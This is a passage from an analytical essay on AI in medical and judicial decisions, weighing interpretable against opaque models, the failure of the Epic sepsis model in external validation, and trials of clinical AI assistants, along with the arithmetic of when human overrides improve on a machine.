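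That jump is surprisingly large, given that the help raised the radiologists' average by only 0.4 points, and it needs confirmation on a larger set of real readings. Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist also improved results on two bigger datasets, but the researchers had simulated the AI's answers in those. *MPD²-Router* (2026) mentions an earlier deferral system, CoDoC, that improved accuracy and reduced workload in medical screening. If the result on the 324 X-rays is confirmed, it favours Rajpurkar and Topol's version of case allocation, in which machine and radiologist still work on some cases together, over a strict division.

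The rule also needs a current estimate of the expert's error rate, which changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the expert's error rate on the blurred scan rose from 15% to 29% as she tired, the machine should keep the scan, because its figure would be 30 and hers 31. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent record and adjusts how many cases it sends her. It beat fixed rules in tests with simulated experts.

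A real hospital would struggle to keep such a record. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years to appear, so the hospital couldn't quickly tell which readings were right. The record would also cover only the cases that the rule sent to the expert, so it wouldn't directly show how well she would now do on the others. To find out, the hospital would have to send her a random share of the cases it normally leaves to the machine, which would use some of the time it had hoped to save.

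## The view that opaque models should be kept out of high-stakes decisions

A hospital usually has to accept answers from a model whose reasoning nobody there can follow, however it divides cases between the model and its staff. Some critics object to this opacity more than to any particular division of the work. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about people's health or liberty should normally rely on interpretable models, and that adding an explanation to an opaque model is a poor substitute.

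Some models, such as deep neural networks, are opaque because they are too complicated for anyone to follow, and others because a company keeps them secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS, the program in *State v. Loomis*, is opaque only because it is secret, since its documentation suggests that people could follow the program if the company published it.

### An explanation is a second model

People usually explain an opaque model by building a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. For instance, a bank might decide on loans with a neural network, then use a simple model to explain to applicants that the network tends to reject people with overdue debts. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model, because its users can read the actual calculation.

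Rudin points out that if a simple model imitated the original perfectly, the bank could use the simple model instead. So if the bank still needs the original, any simple model offered as an explanation must misdescribe it somewhere. If the two models agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%. A careful user could notice those cases because the answers differ, but would find it much harder to notice when the two models reach the same answer for different reasons.

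Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores. Race helped that model predict the scores, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If it uses them nonlinearly, adding race could help a weighted sum of those factors match the scores.

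For images, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that influenced the model. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with two such maps, and the one for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Similarly, a radiologist who sees a bright patch over a lung learns which area influenced the model, but not how the model used it to reach its output.

Explanations can also be wrong because people misread the software's output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a mistake its researchers made with LIME, a popular explanation program. They read the most obvious entry in the output, but it was the wrong one, and every explanation was reversed. They noticed during development, but a hospital that made the same mistake could have told doctors that a dangerous symptom was reassuring.

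*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand an opaque system and use it more accurately. Rudin concedes part of this. She writes that even an explanation added afterward would have revealed that one neural network was using the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's condition. So a rough explanation may reveal a major fault in a model without being reliable enough to justify a decision about one patient. Ferrario and colleagues note that explanations do not reliably help people and AI do better together than either does alone.

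### A rule short enough to check

One of Rudin's alternatives is a point score for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. People get one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one if they are 18 to 24 when released. They lose a point if they are 40 or older. A table converts the total into a risk:

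| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man released at 45 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 1 − 1 = 0, so his estimated risk is 26.9%. If one of those arrests was really of someone else with the same name, his correct score is −1 and his estimated risk is 11.9%. He can find the mistake and show how much it matters without hiring an expert.

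The judge can also see that the score leaves out how serious the current crime was, and can allow for that without counting it twice. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. This matters for the argument that experts should decide because they have information the machine lacks, since an expert who can't see which factors a model already includes can't tell how far to move from its answer.

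A short rule also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% of forms with five entries.

Rules like this look as if somebody made them up, but a computer finds them by searching for the rule with the lowest value of

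share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of conditions

If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds a condition only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A search of this kind produced three rules for predicting arrest within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

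Even a list of three rules can mislead its readers. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets the first rule and might conclude that the prediction is due to his age and sex, but he would get the same prediction at 50. *No silver bullet* argues more generally that people often cannot find explanations that are both correct and free of superfluous conditions just by inspecting an interpretable model. The list also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no earlier offences. Many people would call that unfair, and they can object because they can read the rule.

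Rudin suggests a law under which nobody could use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Neither would ban an opaque model that is clearly more accurate, so their effect would depend on how often interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones.

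### What interpretability costs

Interpretable models can usually match opaque ones on tables of named variables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models identified people who said they had ever had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to an American health survey. The best interpretable model was an additive one, which draws a curve for the effect of each variable and of some pairs of variables, then adds up the results. Its AUROC was 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best opaque model and 0.8405 for logistic regression. The additive model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the opaque model took 19 minutes.

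Two of the variables, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan, were often consequences of the heart attack that the models had to detect. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, roughly 50 times that difference of 0.001. A hospital would therefore have more reason to remove such variables than to pay for a more complex model.

Interpretable models should also be easier to correct, but here that gave little advantage. With one threshold for everyone, the additive model detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the effects that involved sex and adjusting each group's starting level. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they can also be used with an opaque model.

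Other comparisons found that using interpretable models led to a larger loss of accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model had an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The opaque model would therefore correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of positive and negative cases, which could matter in a large screening programme. In the same paper, adding explanations to the opaque model kept its accuracy and lost little of what the additive model would have shown. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were also more accurate, though the loss from using interpretable ones was limited.

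Some models are only partly interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified an opaque model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with weights that the user can inspect. The modified model's accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original's. A doctor could see which past patients influenced a prediction, but not how the model calculated their similarity to her own patient.

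Finding a good interpretable model takes work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no questions, so a hospital would have to try several. Methods that search for very short rules also took much longer to train. This extra work is worth doing when a prison sentence or an operation depends on the result. When the data is in tables, the seller of an opaque model should have to show how much better it performs than the best interpretable one on the buyer's own data.

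The case is much weaker for images, signals and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. In the 1998 comparison on handwritten digits, weighted sums did far worse than a neural network. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes deep networks as more accurate for complex, high-dimensional data, and *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition but thinks developers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. The mammogram-reading systems and diagnostic language models that rival doctors are all opaque. Rudin's proposed law would allow them until somebody built an interpretable model that performed as well.

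### Testing instead of understanding

If the most accurate model for a task is opaque, people need a reason to trust it other than an explanation of how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London would therefore test each model on a specific task against the available alternatives and allow it only for that task. He warns that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can mean more missed diagnoses.

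The comparison with drugs is helpful but incomplete, because tests of a model go out of date faster than tests of a drug. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model can perform differently with a new scanner or after an update.

London and the defenders of interpretable models disagree about a well-known neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. In the data they did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care might have sent patients with asthma home. London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. That is right, but somebody has to notice the mistake. A test against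 past deaths would have missed it, because the prediction was correct. With an interpretable model, a doctor could see before any patient was harmed that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people are justified in believing an opaque model's result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results, even if they can't follow that process. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because developers have checked the program against known answers and experimental data, its results don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, it has a good record in use, and experts have examined it.

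Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot solve the problem, because the program that is supposed to make a model transparent is itself opaque. This is a good argument against adding explanations to an opaque model, but Rudin opposes those too. It does not apply to a point score that anyone can calculate by hand. They also ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. It might for scans, but it would hardly do so for tabular data where interpretable and opaque models differ in AUROC by 0.001.

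Durán and Jongsma also don't think a trustworthy result is enough to decide what to do. Like the surgeons with different thresholds, two doctors can accept the same prediction, such as that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, and still disagree about giving antibiotics before symptoms appear. They therefore want people to stay involved in the decision. Blackman, reviewing the wider debate, finds the case against opaque models compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general.

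In a 2026 paper, Ferrario, Durán and their colleagues apply the same reasoning to a person and a machine working together. A patient should accept the pair's joint answer if the way they work together is reliable. A record of doing better together than either does alone is evidence of reliability, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, a doctor who always followed a perfect machine would be perfectly reliable without improving on it. An unreliable machine can also be part of a reliable team if the doctor checks its answers well.

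Cooperation has to be worth the time it takes as well. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition program nearly always agree, and every extra round of checking delays court cases. They count the gain from working together as worthwhile only if

reduction in error > *λ* × cost of the cooperation

where *λ* is now the smallest improvement that the institution will accept for each unit of cost. This gives hospitals and courts something they can measure. It requires them to record what the person and the machine each concluded separately, and to start collecting evidence again when either changes substantially.

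### Predictions that may not help

Rudin and London both assume that accurate predictions are worth having. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) question this assumption for systems that use machine learning to predict someone's future and then decide how to treat that person. In most of the eight uses they examined, the model predicts something easier to measure than what the institution wants to know.

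| Decision | What the institution wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Risk of crime or of missing court | Re-arrest or failure to appear |
| Investigation of a family | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals |
| Hiring | Job performance | A measure of success at the firm |
| Help for a student | Risk of dropping out | For instance, enrolment next autumn |
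| A loan | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| A welfare check | Risk of suicide | Whether someone rated the risk as high |
| Extra medical care | Medical need | Healthcare costs |
| Life insurance | Insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy |

One of Wang and colleagues' seven objections is that a model may predict the wrong thing. Police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest people in some groups more readily than in others, so a model that predicts arrests well can still be bad at predicting crimes. A correct prediction can also be useless. If a student is likely to leave because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her. The decision may also change the outcome, since higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

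Two more objections concern accuracy. The people a model is used to assess often differ from those in its training data, and social outcomes are hard to predict, as the Fragile Families contest showed. A simple formula with two variables predicted nearly as well as COMPAS did with 137.

A model also cannot be fair in every sense at once. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a model flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40%, but only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%. No adjustment can make all three rates equal across the groups while the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the model wrongly flags no one.

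Another objection is that people need a way to challenge mistakes. In the Netherlands, a welfare-fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents. But a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. The last objection is that people change their behaviour to get a better score. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether defendants agree that some people deserve a beating, and they can easily guess which answer will help their score.

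Making the model interpretable would help with appeals but would leave most of these problems in place. Rudin's point score, for example, also predicts arrests rather than crimes. Wang and colleagues accept that predictions about people can be legitimate, particularly when little is at stake, but they want developers to answer all seven objections before anyone uses a system. Their argument covers a hospital's forecast of which patients will need extra care, but not a radiologist's search for an existing tumour.

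Most of the objections apply to human predictions too. A judge who detains someone as a likely reoffender is also guessing about the future, often with little feedback, so replacing the model with a judge's own forecast would solve little. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives that need less prediction, such as published eligibility rules or, for scarce university places, a lottery among qualified applicants. A court could also help defendants attend their hearings instead of trying to predict who will miss them.

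## Does an advantage on test cases carry over to practice?

Even a model that predicts the right thing may do badly outside the test. Patients in practice may differ from those in the test, and the model may lack relevant facts because nobody collected them. And better decisions may not make patients healthier. A widely used sepsis alarm was an early example of a model that did worse in practice than in testing.

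### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, offered hospitals a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the alarm performed as follows:

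| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight alarms were false. Only 183 alarms, or one in 38, were for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022, STAT reported that the company had begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Epic had also changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

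*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model depended on timing. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before the doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect a serious infection, so the model did little better than chance until a doctor was already suspicious. This was a serious flaw, because an alarm is of little use once the doctor has started treatment.

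### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Two examples are a doctor's order for antibiotics and the word "portable" on the X-rays that Rudin mentions. The training program keeps whatever lowers the penalty, whether it is a shortcut or a symptom.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network's AUROC was 0.93 on other X-rays from those two places and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

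Networks could recognise which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians put in the corner of the image. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious would have scored 0.86. Developers routinely set some cases aside for testing, but this doesn't expose the shortcut, which works just as well on those cases. The problem showed up only on images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training.

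A model that takes no shortcuts can still be affected by dataset shift. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a specialist clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its alarms are right. In a general practice where 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags nine of those 10 and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only one alarm in 12 is right. Its error rates are the same in both places, but doctors in the general practice would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

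New scanners, new treatments and new diseases can change the error rates too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the training data for language models come from rich countries, so the models may be poorly suited to the diseases, note-taking and resources of poorer ones. A doctor who moved from London to Nairobi would have a similar problem, but she would know that she was working in a new setting, and a model may not have that information.

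### Facts that nobody has gathered

The Oxford study that Wachter cites against autonomous AI is a trial led by Andrew Bean and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. About 1,300 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what they would do, such as calling their GP. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group could use anything else, such as a web search.

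The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the chatbots named one in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The control group did at least as well as the chatbot users.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these people were describing someone else's illness, but that explains only part of the failure. The University of Oxford reports that users often did not know what to tell the chatbot, but also that they struggled to separate its good advice from its bad and that small changes in their wording produced very different answers. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, in many conversations the chatbot suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but the user had dropped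 it by the end. A patient with a real headache would also have had to pick out the right suggestion.

An autonomous system that ordered a brain scan itself would not depend on the patient's judgement in this way. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against chatbots that advise the public than against AI that treats patients. Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the trial's clinical lead, told the magazine that AI can have a role in health care, "but not as a physician". The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no group in which a physician questioned the participants. Participants might also have told a physician about a "bad headache", but the physician would probably have asked how bad it was.

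Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main counterexample is AMIE, the Google system that specialists rated above doctors at drawing out patients' complaints. In the reply that Wachter published, they report similar leads for asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body (88% favourable ratings against 35%) and about family history (50% against 21%). But AMIE's 159 consultations were with actors, so their objection to the Oxford trial, that participants were describing someone else's illness, also applies to their own evidence. Here the bias probably favours the machine, because actors give clear answers to any question their script covers, while real patients forget the names of their drugs and some are too embarrassed to mention a symptom.

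An earlier test called CRAFT-MD, described by Harvard Medical School, replaced the human patient with a program. Four language models that did well on exam-style questions did worse when they had to get the same facts by questioning the program. Since no layperson was involved who could have misreported the facts, part of the problem lay in the models' questions. Those models are now old, and Google built AMIE specifically for interviews, so developers may well be able to fix this weakness.

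### An AI that questioned real patients

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), which Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite against Wachter, examined 461 visits by real patients rather than using actors or scenarios. The visits took place at Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic. A program from the company K Health asked each patient about 25 questions and used the patient's medical record before making its recommendations.

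The clinic had 1,023 visits in the period. Sensible Medicine traces how the researchers got from there to 461:

| Step | Visits removed | Visits left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only common complaints | 290 | 733 |
| Remove incomplete records | 94 | 639 |
| Remove visits where the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything | 133 | 506 |
| Remove visits handled by a clinician who was not a physician | 45 | 461 |

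The 133 visits without a recommendation matter most. The AI gave advice in 79% of the visits that reached that step, and reviewers rated 77.1% of that advice optimal, so it gave optimal advice in only about 61% of those visits. That is below the physicians' 67.1%, but nobody rated the physicians on the visits where the AI gave no advice, and they may have done worse there too. If their rate on those visits was also 67.1%, a clinic that used the AI's advice when available and a physician's otherwise would get optimal recommendations in about 75% of visits.

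The judges were physicians, but they knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, took part in the data extraction, analysis and judging, and employed eight of the authors. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two judges disagreed so much that a third was needed. According to epocrates, the AI and the physician scored equally in 67.9% of comparisons, the AI scored higher in 20.8% and the physician scored higher in 11.3%.

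Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians did worse "even though physicians had access to the AI's recommendations", but Zeltzer and colleagues say only that the physicians "may or may not have viewed them". In ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*, Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, calls this its major uncertainty, because the physicians had to scroll down to see the recommendations. Unless they had read them, the result is not evidence against physicians overriding the AI.

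Despite these problems, the study is still the best answer to Wachter's point about prepared facts, but nobody checked whether patients who received the better-rated treatment recovered sooner.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Agweyu and colleagues checked what happened to patients in a trial at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. At these clinics, clinical officers with a three-year diploma do most of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The trial tested AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, with suggestions that the officer could ignore.

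The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned the patients after three and 14 days. Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, also unaware of the groups, decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

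| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admission to hospital or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Antibiotics for patients with a fever | 76% | 79% |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The officers' records were better with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel approved of the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds that it approved of the treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The tool cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

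The failure rates look slightly worse with AI Consult, but after adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated 23% lower odds of failure. The reversal probably arose because the two groups had very different shares of each clinic's patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

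| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic with more failures. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the margin of error runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so AI Consult may have no benefit.

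### Fewer errors, but the same number of sick patients

An earlier study of the same tool seems far more positive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the Penda clinics. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper, and both organizations had an interest in a good result, but the better records in the later trial are consistent with these findings.

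Both studies also found no clear difference in patient outcomes. In follow-up calls for the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A rough calculation shows how AI Consult could prevent many errors but have little measurable effect on patients' health. Korom and colleagues report that it prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that was 16% of all diagnostic errors, about 35 visits in 100 had one without the tool. But only two patients in 100 had a treatment failure in the later trial. Even if diagnostic errors caused all of those failures, about 94% of the errors did no harm that the trial could measure. If the prevented errors were also as dangerous as the rest, preventing 16% of the errors would prevent about 16% of the failures, or three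 per 1,000 patients.

Three fewer failures per 1,000 is well within the trial's margin of error. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about chance and differences between officers, detecting a 16% relative fall would take more than 80,000 patients.

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that primary care deals largely with common conditions, including many that clear up by themselves. Misdiagnosing a mild viral infection counts as an error, but the patient still recovers within days.

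Some of the improvement may also have been in record-keeping rather than care. The reviewers in both studies worked from records, so they could not distinguish a question the clinician asked but did not write down from one she never asked. AI Consult reminded clinicians of missing entries, and officers in the trial could copy its suggestions into their notes. The largest reduction in the 2025 study, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which are the easiest to correct by writing more. The measured improvement also depended on the grader. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded them.

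Finally, a tool cannot help patients if clinicians ignore it. Korom and colleagues write that their results depended on an active campaign to get clinicians to use AI Consult, whereas the trial added no incentives. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-light advice and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

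GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a current model might prevent more errors. But when 20 in 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, even a perfect model could prevent at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. An accurate model can do more good where mistakes are both common and dangerous.

### Faster diagnosis without better diagnosis

In another recent trial, the assistant did not even improve decisions on paper. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues published the ALLIANCE trial as a preprint in August 2026. They tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union, on 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. Each physician diagnosed three rare rheumatic diseases from published case reports, first alone and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve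 doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) give the results:

| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% | |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | |

The last column shows that Prof. Valmed alone was right about as often as physicians with a search engine, so it had no advantage in accuracy to pass on. This contradicts Yesil Science's presentation of the trial as a case of a capable model whose ability "fails to translate into better human decisions". Prof. Valmed did provide speed, which may be valuable in a busy clinic. The physicians also became more confident than their accuracy justified. In the AI group, average confidence was 57%, while a third of the answers were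 right.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that physicians did better with an assistant. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. Physicians using Prof. Valmed also scored ten points higher on this measure, but that study had only three cases and 82 physicians, so the difference could have been due to chance. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their main conclusions suggest. Both used simulated patients, so neither can show whether AI assistance would lead to better treatment.

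### Machine alone, expert alone, or both

A hospital choosing between the four views would want a trial that randomly assigned patients to a machine, an expert or both together, and recorded who recovered. Researchers have so far carried out only parts of such a trial. ALLIANCE tested all three arrangements, but on written cases. The Kenyan trial measured what happened to patients, but had no group assigned to the machine alone. The Swedish screening trial counted cancers that appeared after a normal result, but a radiologist read every exam.

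*AI-Based EMG Reporting* compares physicians alone, an AI alone, and physicians using the AI on reports of electrical tests of nerves and muscles. Physicians scored 0.94 with or without the AI, and the AI alone scored 0.70. The result is a useful warning about this AI, but it provides little evidence about what happens when an AI outperforms the experts it assists.

Large studies of routine care often measure whether clinicians agree with the AI. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians in 102,059 online visits chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They could see the list when they chose, so the figure may reflect the AI's accuracy, its influence on them, or both.

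The full comparison is hard to run. Medical Economics notes that rules on liability, approval and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone in live care. Sample size is also a problem if the trial counts only the most serious outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues were advised that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

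The trial would be much easier to run if it studied a condition that often has bad outcomes. If a fifth of patients normally did poorly, about 2,300 patients in each group would be enough to detect a 16% improvement between any two of the three arrangements. Researchers could start with a condition that worsens slowly, such as high blood pressure, so that a doctor who checked the results every few weeks could withdraw the machine before its mistakes did lasting harm.

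## Does an expert's final say improve on the machine's advice?

Researchers have not yet run that full comparison on patients, but they have run it more than a hundred times on written cases, images and other test material. On average, people with a machine's advice do better than they would alone, but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever is better. But some people improve on machines that outperform them, and some ways of combining answers work much better than letting one person make the final decision.

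### The odds an override has to beat

Whether an expert's review reduces errors depends, as before, on the machine's accuracy *a*, the share *c* of its errors that she corrects and the share *w* of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. The condition for a net gain can also be written as a ratio:

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right, which are 9 to 1 for a machine with 90% accuracy and 99 to 1 for one with 99%. To improve on the first machine, an expert must be more than nine times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. The same threshold applied to a single new fact, such as the professor's broken leg.

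Suppose she corrects 30% of the machine's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers, so her ratio is 6. In 1,000 cases, the result depends on which machine she works with:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Machine alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 35 | 700 right | 755 right |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 900 right | 885 right |

She breaks even at an accuracy of about 86%, where the odds are 6 to 1. An override is in effect a diagnostic test for the machine's errors, with *c* as its sensitivity and *w* as its false alarm rate. As with any test, the rarer the condition, the more of the positive results are false. (If a case has more than two possible answers, *c* counts only the overrides that land on the right one.)

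### Seven clinical tasks

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the rule from the first section, that right overrides must outnumber wrong ones. They add a matching rule for an expert who is more accurate than the machine. If the pair always keeps an answer that she and the machine agree on, it beats each of them alone exactly when her switches to the machine's answer are right more often than wrong.

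They then examined seven sets of readings in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the machine's and made a final decision. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their counts, show the clinicians' ratio *c*/*w* and the ratio the clinicians needed to beat the machine.

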